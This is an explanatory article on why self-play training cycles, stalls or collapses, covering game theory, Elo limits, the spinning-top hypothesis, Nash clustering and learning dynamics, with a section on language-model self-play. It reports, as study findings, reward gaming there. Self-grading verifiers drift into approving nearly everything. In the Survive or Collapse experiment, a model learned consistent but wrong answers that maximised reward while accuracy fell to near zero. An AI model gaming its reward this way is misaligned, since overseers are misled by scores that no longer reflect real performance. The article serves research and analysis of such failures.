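# Why self-play improvement cycles or stalls, and what that means for self-generated training signals

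## What self-play is and what counts as progress

Self-play means training an AI system against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes its behaviour to increase that score. To learn chess by self-play, a program needs the rules, a very large number of games against itself, and a procedure that turns each result into a small change in how it plays, but no teacher or record of human games. The method has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and several video games. Since about 2024, researchers have also applied it to language models, which write problems for themselves and learn from their attempts to solve them.

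Self-play is attractive because the training material never runs out and the opponents get stronger as the learner improves. In practice, many self-play runs cycle through the same strategies, stop improving or get worse. Distinguishing these outcomes from real progress is harder than it seems and requires some terminology.

### The basic loop

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with a single method, is about the cleanest example of the self-play loop. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), the neural network starts with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense. The network chooses the moves for both sides, helped by a search that looks ahead from each position. The rules of the game determine the result, which is scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and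 −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network slightly to bring its predicted results closer to the actual ones, and its move choices before searching closer to those the search produced. The updated network plays both sides in the next batch of games, so its opponent has changed slightly too.

In self-play, the learner supplies its own opponent and therefore every position that comes up in training, but the rules of the game decide who wins. In chess, for example, the network's predictions cannot change whether a position is checkmate. A source of correctness that the learner cannot change is an *external anchor*. Its opposite is a *self-generated training signal*, which is a reward, label or critique that comes from the model being trained.

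Self-play designs differ in which copy of itself the learner faces. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new network began generating the training games only after it won more than 55% of its games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped that test and always uses the latest parameters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The simplest design, in which the learner only plays its most recent self, is called vanilla self-play.

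### The vocabulary of games

Most of the theory concerns *symmetric zero-sum games* between two players. The *payoff* is the number a player receives at the end, which in rock-paper-scissors is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss, and symmetric because both players have the same options and the same payoff rules. Chess is not quite symmetric, since White moves first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) makes it symmetric by treating two games, in which each player plays White once, as a single game.

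A *strategy*, which machine-learning papers usually call a "policy", is a rule for what to do in every situation. "Always play rock" is one, and so is a trained chess network. A *mixed strategy* attaches probabilities to several strategies, such as rock, paper and scissors at one third each. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper".

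*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of a *Nash equilibrium* as a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random with equal probability. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average against any opponent, so it is the natural replacement for "the best player" in games without a single best player.

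*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that. It is the average amount per game that a best-responding opponent wins against the strategy. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. Playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because "always paper" wins half the games and loses a quarter. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0. In chess or Dota 2 nobody can compute the best response, so researchers train an opponent against the frozen agent and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a stronger opponent might win more.

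The *Elo rating*, familiar from chess, turns match results into one number per player. On the usual chess scale the expected score of player A against player B is

$$E_{A} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where R is the rating and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. Only differences enter the formula, so a rating means nothing apart from the pool of players behind it. The formula also assumes that one number per player is enough. In rock-paper-scissors each of the three pure strategies beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating, and Elo forecasts an even match between rock and paper.

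### From backgammon to language models

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 already learned by playing itself, but modern self-play starts with TD-Gammon, a backgammon network built at IBM. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the network started from random weights and learned by choosing the moves for both sides. A later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. AlphaZero followed in 2017. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, and later that year the system in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II by training within a population of rivals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces the later use of self-play in language models from SPIN, which fine-tunes a model against its own previous iteration,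 to systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which the model also invents the problems. Work on games and robots continues too, and in September 2026 Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) described a humanoid robot that learned soccer in simulation by playing recent versions of itself.

Self-play systems for language models replace the two players of a board game with three roles. A *proposer* sets a problem, a *solver* attempts it and a *verifier* grades the attempt. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both proposer and solver. In one of its task types, the proposer writes a short program and an input, the solver predicts the output, and a Python interpreter runs the program to check the prediction. The names of the roles vary. The proposer is called a "conjecturer" in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a "challenger"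 in R-Zero and a "questioner" elsewhere.

What a system uses as its verifier matters more than the label. A Python interpreter is an external check, like the rules of chess. Other systems let the model grade its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that the reward can then rise either because the answers improved or because the grader became more lenient. In the extreme case, called "always-yes collapse", the grader approves nearly everything.

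The proposer and solver also have different jobs, so the game between them is not symmetric, and the terms above apply only loosely. A rising solver score may mean only that the problems have become easier, so the concern about what the score measures still applies fully. This concern is easiest to see in games.

### Beating the last version is not the same as being stronger

Self-play rewards a learner for beating its current opponent, which is itself or a recent copy. Its designers want a player that is stronger in general. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption that connects the two, which is that if each new version beats the one before it, it also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a *transitive* game, where A beating B and B beating C guarantees that A beats C, but it can fail completely in a *non-transitive*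 game, which contains loops. DeepMind's example is a learner that prefers rock, switches to paper because paper beats rock, then moves on to scissors and eventually returns to rock.

Rating each version of a player only against its predecessor can show large gains where there has been no progress. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. The second version favours paper in the same proportions, the third favours scissors, and the fourth favours rock again. Counting draws as half a win, each new version scores 74.5% against the one before, which is a gain of about 186 Elo points. The fourth version is therefore rated nearly 560 points above the first, although the two play identically. An opponent who notices their habit can beat either by an average of 0.7 points a game, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. If the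 first three versions had all played one another and been rated on those results together, they would have received equal ratings.

Passing a promotion test like AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule does not establish overall progress, because the test compares the new player with only one earlier player. The training reward is even less useful for measuring progress. When the same network plays both sides, each win is also a loss, so the average reward is zero throughout training.

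According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where nothing is hidden and players move in turn. In games such as poker, it can oscillate and produce policies that an opponent can easily exploit. A convergence proof is little help in judging whether a particular network has improved, so researchers need to test it against opponents from outside the self-play loop.

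Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero's rating with that of Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of their 100 games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) covers a harder case, an online strategy game where players have hidden information and cycles are a real possibility. The agent trained only against its current self, then played on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. So vanilla self-play can work in such a game, but the ladder results were needed to show that it had.

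Berner and colleagues measured OpenAI Five's progress against 83 frozen reference agents, rated from 0 for a random player to 254 for the version that beat the world champions. Each new version played reference agents of similar skill. The references' ratings stayed fixed, so a new version's rating could not rise just because the whole pool had drifted upwards. The design is good, but most of the reference agents came from OpenAI Five's own training history, so these matches could not reveal a weakness they all shared with the new version. Matches against people provided a check for such weaknesses. In a four-day public trial the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, yet 29 teams beat it at least once. A high win rate against whoever chooses to play is strong evidence of skill, but it does not measure how exploitable the system is.

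### Cycling, stall and collapse

Three kinds of failure are often called "instability", though they look different on a chart and probably need different remedies. In *cycling*, each new version beats the last, but the sequence returns to strategies it had already abandoned. In a *stall*, measured ability stops rising even though training continues. In a *collapse*, measured ability falls, often while the training reward still climbs.

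| | Newest version against the one before | Newest version on a fixed outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Wins more than half | Rises |
| Cycling | Wins more than half | Average roughly level; results against single opponents rise and fall in turn |
| Stall | Usually near half | Level against every opponent |
| Collapse | No reliable pattern | Falls |

Cycling and stalling are easy to confuse because averaging results across opponents hides the difference. Against a test panel of pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors, every version in the example above averages exactly zero, which looks like a stall. Against pure rock alone, successive versions average 0, +0.7, −0.7 and 0 again. Checking for a cycle requires separate results for each opponent and, ideally, old versions to play against.

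*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows both stall and collapse in one experimental setup. A small language model proposed Python programs and learned to predict what they print. Its accuracy on a separate validation set rose from about 14% to 71% when a filter admitted only programs that ran properly and gave the same output twice, and the reward was based on checking answers against the real output. Accuracy rose quickly until about step 160, more slowly until about step 440, and then stopped improving. This stall was fairly benign, since the model kept what it had learned.

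The researchers then removed the filter and rewarded each answer for matching the model's other attempts at the same problem. Within roughly 200 steps, the reward was close to its maximum while accuracy on the training problems was close to zero, and validation accuracy ended below 1%. The model had learned to give matching answers that were almost always wrong, so the run would have looked very successful if judged by reward alone.

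The choice of outside test matters too. In another run, Pu and colleagues let through 40% of the programs that the filter should have rejected. Accuracy on output prediction, the task the model was training on, fell to 0.4%. An average over several tasks did not reveal this drop, since it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

Self-play can also collapse in games. OpenAI repeated its Dota 2 training with every item the final system supported available from the start. One item, a weapon that its owner drops on dying and enemies can pick up, set off a feedback loop in which skill against the reference opponents declined. With that weapon banned, skill kept rising. The rules still determined the winner of every game correctly, so correct results alone did not keep the system improving.

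A model learning a board game through self-play generates its own opponents, but the rules of the game determine who wins. A language model may generate its own problems, answers and grades, which leaves much less of the training loop outside its influence. In both cases, the question is when a self-generated signal leads to real improvement.

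## The ranked part and the cyclic part of a game

Most games that people play seem to lie between purely transitive games and purely cyclic ones like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game, in which each player has a fixed rating, and a cyclic game, in which no player is better than any other on average.

### Splitting a game in two

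A function φ(v, w) describes the game by giving agent v's result against agent w. An agent here is a complete player, such as a neural network with particular weights. A positive value is a win for v, a negative value is a loss and zero is a tie. Because the game is zero-sum, swapping the two agents flips the sign, and mathematicians call such a function antisymmetric:

$$\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$$

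If luck plays a part, φ can be v's probability of winning minus one half, or the logarithm of v's odds.

To find the ranked part, give every agent a rating f(v) equal to its average result against the whole collection of agents. The difference between two ratings is the transitive part of the game, and the cyclic part, ψ, is whatever remains:

$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + \psi(v,w)$$

We can prove this by averaging both sides over all opponents w. The left side becomes f(v), by definition. On the right, the ratings f(w) average to zero because every win in the collection is another agent's loss. That leaves f(v) plus the average of ψ, so ψ must average to zero for every agent. This means an agent's gains from the cyclic part against some opponents are equal to its losses from it against others.

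Suppose A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.5 and A beats C by 0.4. Counting each player's tie with itself, the average margins are 0.3 for A, 0 for B and −0.3 for C. If we use these averages as ratings, the differences between them predict that A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.3 and A beats C by 0.6. The cyclic part is the remaining 0.2 in favor of A against B, B against C and C against A, the same pattern as rock-paper-scissors. Here the cyclic part is too small to change who wins. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.2, C would beat A by 0.1 and the three would form a real cycle.

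"Transitive" therefore has a stricter meaning in the theorem than in ordinary use. A, B and C have an obvious ranking, but their game still has a cyclic part because A's margin over C does not equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C.

The rating f is an average, which can mislead. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players. The first beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and the second almost always beats the third. If those win rates are 51% and 99%, the second player has the best average and gets the top rating, even though it loses to the first 51% of the time.

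The split also depends on which players are in the collection. With one copy of each, rock, paper and scissors all average zero. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's average to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25, although none of the players has changed. Near-copies of a player can also distort Elo ratings, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). Removing scissors altogether eliminates the cyclic part, and paper then looks plainly better than rock. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems hopelessly outclassed may belong to a loop whose other members nobody has found yet. That caution applies to every measurement below.

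### Why self-play climbs one part and circles in the other

In a purely transitive game, the result is f(v) − f(w) and the learner can change only f(v), so whatever helps against one opponent helps equally against all of them. In principle, a learner could train against a single fixed opponent forever, but in practice results saturate. Under the Elo formula, a player 800 points ahead scores 99%, and a small further improvement raises its expected score about a twenty-fifth as much as it would against an equal opponent. Self-play solves this by always supplying an opponent of about the learner's own strength.

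In a purely cyclic game there is nothing to climb. Balduzzi and colleagues' standard example is the *disc game*, in which each agent is a point in a disc of radius 1 and

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$$

Geometrically, this is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. The best response to any opponent away from the centre is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from that opponent. Starting at (1, 0) and always moving to the best response gives this sequence:

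| Version | Position | Result against the version before | Result against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | | |
| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 (same agent) |

Each version beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, the fourth loses to the first, and the fifth is the first again.

Smaller steps make the problem harder to see. If each new version moves only 10 degrees clockwise around the rim, each of the first 17 successors beats every version before it, so testing them against the entire history of the run would show uninterrupted progress. The 18th successor ties with the original, and the 19th loses to it.

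The only unbeatable agent in the disc game is the centre, (0, 0), which ties with every agent. An agent's exploitability is its distance from the centre. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that the best direction of change depends only on the opponent's position. This direction is at right angles to the line from the centre to the opponent. In self-play the opponent is the learner itself, so the direction leads around the centre and never towards it. Many learning rules share this difficulty.

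The same formula can also produce a perfectly ranked game. If every agent has a second coordinate of 1 (setting aside the limit on the radius), the result is v₁ − w₁, the difference between two ratings. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game is fully cyclic if its players surround the centre and fully ranked if they do not, so whether a cycle appears depends on the players present as well as on the rules. Any table of results, converted to log-odds, is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is ranked.

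### The spinning top

Chess programs have improved enormously through self-play, so chess cannot behave like the disc game at every skill level. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents the strength of a strategy, and width represents how much cycling occurs among strategies at that level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where the weakest strategies are, widest at middling skill, and narrow again near the best play.

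The argument for this shape starts from what makes a game worth playing. People need to feel that practice makes them better, which requires a strong ranked part. They also want a variety of styles, such as chess openings that do well against some replies and badly against others, and this variety creates loops among players of similar skill. Style should matter less near the top, since a very strong player can counter most styles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The researchers call games with this shape *Games of Skill*.

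In the simplest version, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and every loop lies within a single layer. The layers widen up to some level and narrow above it.

Suppose a learner keeps a population of past agents and adds only newcomers that beat all of them. Such a newcomer cannot come from a layer below the population's best member. If the population is large enough to hold a whole layer, that layer eventually runs out of newcomers, and the next newcomer must come from a higher layer. If the population is too small, the learner can forget old styles and lose to them again. Vanilla self-play is the extreme case of a small population, with only one member.

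The required size depends on where training starts. A program with a good search procedure, or one that first imitates human experts, may begin above the widest layer and need far fewer opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest this is one reason some systems managed with simple self-play while AlphaStar used a league. This is plausible, but they inferred each system's starting level from its training method, so the comparison only illustrates the hypothesis.

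### Nash clustering

Real games do not divide cleanly into layers, so the researchers needed a looser way to separate strength from cycling. Their method, *Nash clustering*, starts from a table of results between every pair of sampled strategies.

1. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a mixture of strategies that does not lose on average to any strategy in it.
2. Put every strategy that has a positive probability in that mixture into the first cluster.
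3. Remove those strategies from the table, compute the equilibrium of what remains and make its members the second cluster.
4. Continue until no strategies are left.

A cluster's place in the order measures strength, and its size measures how much cycling there is at that strength. For example, a game might have five strategies: rock, paper, scissors, a "master" that beats all the others and a "quitter" that loses to all the others. The first equilibrium is the master alone. With the master removed, the equilibrium mixes rock, paper and scissors equally, which leaves the quitter as the last cluster. The clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, so the game is shaped like a small spinning top, widest in the middle.

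The order holds between clusters but not always between individual strategies. If two clusters play each other and each chooses its best mixture, the earlier cluster never loses on average, although one of its members may lose to some member of the later cluster. In training, a strategy that beats every member of a complete cluster is guaranteed to belong to a stronger one. Such a strategy would also beat any mixture of those members on average. If it belonged to the same cluster or a weaker one, it would have been in the table when the equilibrium was computed, and the equilibrium mixture does not lose on average to any strategy in that table.

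A table may have several equilibria, so the researchers always chose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its probability as evenly as possible. This choice favours large clusters, and they acknowledge that it can make the top look heavier than necessary.

### Nine games and a critical population size

The experiments covered nine games: Tic-Tac-Toe, its reversed form (making a line loses), Connect Four, StarCraft II, small-board Hex, and Go and Quoridor on two small board sizes each. Even Tic-Tac-Toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that differ in some situation, so a complete analysis was not feasible.

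For the eight board games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated 2,000 players per game. Most used a search that looks zero to nine moves ahead, and the rest used a search based on simulated games. Looking further ahead makes a player stronger, and different random seeds make players with the same search depth behave differently. Some players tried to lose, to fill in the weak end of the spinning-top shape. The researchers played all pairs against each other and removed strategies with identical results, which left about 1,000 agents per game. For StarCraft II, they used an existing table of results among 900 agents from AlphaStar's training. All nine games showed the predicted shape, with the largest clusters at medium strength.

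They then simulated training on these tables. The population began with the k weakest agents. At each step, they replaced its oldest member with a new agent that beat the current population on average. They picked the weakest agent that qualified, to imitate a learner that improves only as much as it needs to beat the population.

Small populations cycled. Somewhat larger ones reached higher levels before getting stuck in cycles. Beyond a critical size, which varied between games, training reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. What looks like a stall on a chart could therefore be a cycle that a larger population would escape. But the simulation only picked agents from a finished list, and no network learned anything new. It shows how the loops in the table would affect a cautious learner, but not how many opponents a real training run needs. The size of the widest layer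 is also unknown in practice, since finding it would require working through the whole game.

A population of one was enough to avoid cycling in one comparison game, an artificial game built from Elo ratings. In another, the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling, because there is no higher level to reach.

*Blotto* is a more interesting exception. In the version tested, each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and wins each field where they have more units than the opponent. The clusters keep growing towards the top. The fields are interchangeable, so reordering an allocation does not change its overall strength, but a player who always uses the same order is easy to beat. An allocation such as 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 has 120 orderings. Playing well requires mixing many of these, so better players need more variety. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, showed a similar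 pattern. Both games require players to stay unpredictable, so the hypothesis may fit games with hidden information or simultaneous moves less well. However, StarCraft II is also such a game, and two toy games are not enough to settle the question.

### Cycles of enormous length

The DeepMind researchers also proved that ordinary games contain very long loops. They call a game *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. For any pattern of wins and losses, such a game contains about 2ⁿ strategies whose results against each other follow that pattern, which can be a single loop through all of them.

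Tic-Tac-Toe is 5.58-bit communicative, so it contains a loop of at least 47 strategies. For Go, the proof divides the 19 × 19 board into two halves of 180 points each. Each player fills one half, and the order in which it places its stones encodes a message. The possible orders can encode at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota, the lower bound is 36,000 bits. The theorem gives only minimum lengths. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, is zero-bit communicative because a player's only move settles the result, but it contains a loop of three strategies.

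These numbers are less alarming than they look because of how the strategies are constructed. Each strategy opens by signalling an identity number. Once both players have read each other's numbers, they look up the prearranged result and play to produce it. In Go, the player due to lose resigns. No sensible player would communicate so carefully and then lose on purpose.

The theorem shows that the loops exist but gives very little indication of whether they would ever come up in training. It does rule out the remedy of listing all the possible loops and training against each. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not prove the spinning-top shape, because it leaves open how loops are distributed across skill levels.

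For Tic-Tac-Toe, the researchers also limited the strategies to those that search a given number of moves ahead and recalculated the length of the loop that the theorem guarantees. That length fell rapidly as the search deepened. The calculation didn't rely on a sample of agents, but it measures how much players can signal through their moves, and ordinary differences in style may shrink at a different rate.

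### Human players of chess and xiangqi

A weakened chess engine does not play like a weak human, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used human games instead of search programs with different depths in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They collected more than a billion game records from two online platforms, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month.

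Individual people rarely play each other often enough to fill a table, so the researchers sorted players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. They filled the table with the average results between bands, applied Nash clustering, and counted loops of three. Both measures peaked between about 1300 and 1700 Elo in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both platforms. In a simulated training process like DeepMind's, populations of 50 or more reached the strongest bands.

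Most players' ratings fall in the same range, and players often complain of getting stuck there. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the loops are one possible cause, because a player at that level has to learn answers to many different styles.

Missing data could explain at least part of the peak. When two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used the result that the Elo formula predicts, and Elo predictions contain no loops. These gaps should be most common at the extremes, where there are few players, so the method makes both ends of the scale look more ranked than the data can support.

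The results for the middle bands are real but noisy. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, two bands 10 points apart should differ by about 0.03 per game. The standard error would shrink to that size only after roughly 1,100 games between them. With fewer games, chance will often make the lower band look stronger, and a few such reversals are enough to create loops. Bands also average over thousands of people, which could hide real loops between individual styles. The direction of the overall error is therefore hard to guess, and the location of the peak is weak evidence.

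*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to xiangqi (Chinese chess) and again found the widest clusters at middling ratings. It used only a little over 10,000 games. Spread evenly over 50 rating bands, that would be about eight games per pair of bands, so noise and filled gaps are more serious concerns here.

The same researchers report a loop among three successive versions of an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program, with winning rates of 62%, 54% and 63% around the loop. Unlike the human data, this is direct evidence about self-play. The loop depends on all three results, however, and each pair played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, a 54% winning rate is less than one standard error from an even match. A few thousand more games between the same three versions would settle whether the loop is real.

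Bertrand and colleagues compared individual strong players instead of rating bands. They used 4.7 million Lichess games, restricted to players rated at least 2400 facing opponents rated at least 2200, and examined the largest disc game in the table of results. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, that component was fully ranked. In StarCraft II tournament data, the largest component was less cleanly ranked, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

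The chess result fits a spinning top that narrows at high skill. It also supports the worry about noise, because the ranking became clearer as the researchers required more games per pair. The result does not test the middle of the skill range, where the hypothesis predicts the most cycling. It also covers only the largest component, so smaller loops may remain.

### How much depends on the sample

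Any test of the spinning top uses a tiny selection of strategies, and the selection method can produce some of the shape. In the board-game experiments, the bottom is narrow partly because the researchers added players that try to lose. The selection method also narrows the top. A player's random seed matters only when its search fails to reach the end of the game. Tic-Tac-Toe lasts at most nine moves, so all 50 players with a nine-move search play identically and count as one once duplicates are removed. Many different perfect strategies exist that this sample could not include, although one can argue that the narrowing fits the hypothesis, since perfect play leaves less room for style.

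The StarCraft II data have a different problem, which Czarnecki and colleagues discuss. No AlphaStar agent tried to lose, so one would expect the sample to have a wide base. The base was narrow because later agents had trained to beat the early ones, while the early ones were never trained against the later ones. The researchers therefore describe the result as the shape of AlphaStar's league and not necessarily of StarCraft II.

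The appendix to "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" contains probably the paper's most important qualification. It describes a purely random game that has the same spinning-top shape. Each strategy gets a skill level from a bell curve, and each pairing gets an additional random advantage. Most strategies have middling skill, so the middle has enough near-equals for random advantages to form loops.

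The researchers present this as a simple model of a Game of Skill, which is fair. It also means that finding a spinning top in a sample is weak evidence about chess or Go in particular, because almost any mixture of skill and chance would produce one if most of the sampled players were average. A stronger test would sample the same number of strategies at each skill level and check whether the middle levels still had more loops. The board-game experiments varied search depth to try to cover skill levels evenly, but could not guarantee this. The chess study did not control for uneven sampling, and its cyclicity peaked at the skill level with the most players.

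Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, offer a different reason why competition so often looks ranked. They assume that an agent's traits are numbers and that small changes in them produce small, smooth changes in results. Among agents close to a point z, the result is then approximately

$$\phi(x,y) \approx r(x) - r(y) + (x-z)^{\top} H\,(y-z)$$

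where r is a local rating and H is a matrix that describes how the two agents' traits interact. The ranked part shrinks in proportion to the differences between agents, while the interaction term, which contains the loops, shrinks with their square. Make the agents ten times more alike, and the ranked margins become ten times smaller but the cyclic ones a hundred times smaller. A group of very similar competitors will almost certainly have a clear ranking, whatever the game.

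An exception occurs at an equilibrium inside the range of possible traits, where the local rating is flat and the ranked part loses its advantage. If agents have more than one trait, loops can persist there no matter how similar the agents become.

On this account, elite chess players might form a ranking because they have learned to play alike, even if chess has many loops among strong but unusual strategies. Successive versions in a self-play run also differ only slightly, so comparisons among recent ones will tend to show a ranking even in a game full of loops, as with the 10-degree steps around the disc. Older or deliberately different opponents are a much better test for loops.

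In Go, such opponents revealed a cycle. Cebra and Strang cite earlier work, which found programs that beat superhuman Go systems but lose to human amateurs. The amateurs lose to the superhuman systems, so the cycle runs from amateur level to well above the best humans. Perfect play cannot be part of any such cycle, so cycles must eventually disappear as play approaches perfection, but a program can be far stronger than any human and still be far from perfect.

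## Why learning rules circle an equilibrium and how they are made to settle

A learner can settle on a stable strategy even in a game whose strategies beat each other in a loop. Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium, which is to play each move with equal probability, and whether a learner reaches it depends on its update rule, which turns past results into its next strategy. Some rules make the learner circle the equilibrium forever and others make it drift away, but fairly small changes to these rules can make it converge.

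### Three rules for rock-paper-scissors

The crudest rule is to play the best response to the last opponent, which in rock-paper-scissors cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Over a full cycle each move is played a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium only by coincidence. If winning with rock counted double, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, but this rule would still play all three equally often.

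*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses the best response (BR) to the average of everything played so far. After k rounds with average strategy π, the rule in Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, is

$$\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_k)$$

Suppose the first move is rock, and the learner switches only when another move is strictly better. It plays rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The learner keeps cycling, but each run is only three rounds longer than the last while the history grows much faster, so each run moves the average less. The average's exploitability falls from 0.3 after 10 rounds to 0.13 after 46 and about 0.008 after 10,000, while the move the learner is playing has an exploitability of 1 throughout.

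The third rule changes the strategy gradually. In *replicator dynamics*, originally a model of natural selection, the probability of each action grows in proportion to how much better it does than the current average. When a rock-paper-scissors player faces an exact copy of itself, that average is zero. Writing r, p and s for the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors gives

$$\frac{\dot r}{r} = s-p, \qquad \frac{\dot p}{p} = r-s, \qquad \frac{\dot s}{s} = p-r$$

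The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. A player that starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a product of 0.03125, so it can never reach the equal mixture, whose product is 1/27, or about 0.037. Instead, it travels around a closed loop towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock, with each probability swinging between 0.19 and 0.5. Its exploitability varies between about 0.13 and 0.27.

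A computer has to take steps of some finite size, and that makes things worse. The step-by-step version of the replicator rule is *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of its payoff u and then rescales:

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\,e^{\eta u_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j x_j\,e^{\eta u_j}$$

Here η is the step size. The three payoffs add up to zero, so each step divides the product by Z³. Because the exponential curve bends upwards and the average payoff is zero, Z is greater than 1 everywhere except at the equilibrium. The product therefore falls at every step, and the closed loop becomes an outward spiral. With η = 0.3, the first step from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) lowers the product from 0.03125 to 0.0311. Halving the step size cuts the drop per step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps in a loop, so it only halves the drop per loop.

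James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that multiplicative weights drifts to the edge of the strategy space in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) showed that its distance from the equilibrium grows geometrically within any fixed region around the equilibrium.

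### The average settles but the player does not

Over a full loop, the replicator strategy averages to the equilibrium. Each probability ends the loop where it started, so its growth rate must have averaged zero. Rock's growth rate is s − p, so scissors and paper have the same average probability. The same reasoning applied to the other two growth rates shows that all three probabilities average one third, although the player may never use that mixture.

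An iterate is the strategy after a given number of updates. A learning rule has *average-iterate convergence* if the average of its iterates approaches the equilibrium, and *last-iterate convergence* if the current strategy itself does. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play has average-iterate convergence in every two-player zero-sum game.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that even the average can fail to settle outside zero-sum games. One version of his counterexample is rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both players get 0 for a tie. If two players start on different moves, fictitious play takes them around the six combinations that are not ties, and they repeat each combination for a run of rounds before moving to the next. Each run is eventually about 47% longer than the previous one, so the latest run makes up nearly a third of all rounds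 played by the time it ends, which is enough to keep the average swinging.

The average strategy is enough to solve a game on paper, but training a neural network normally produces a single network, the last iterate. Averaging the parameters of all the versions does not generally produce the average strategy, since a network halfway between a rock player and a paper player need not play half rock and half paper. To play the average strategy, one can save every version and pick one at random before each game, or train a second network to imitate the average, as neural fictitious self-play does.

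In practice, a cruder average can still help. Straka and colleagues kept a running average of their Generals.io network's parameters, weighted towards recent versions, and the averaged network consistently played better than the latest version. No theorem about average strategies covers this kind of parameter averaging. A plausible but tentative explanation is that it smooths out noise and small oscillations.

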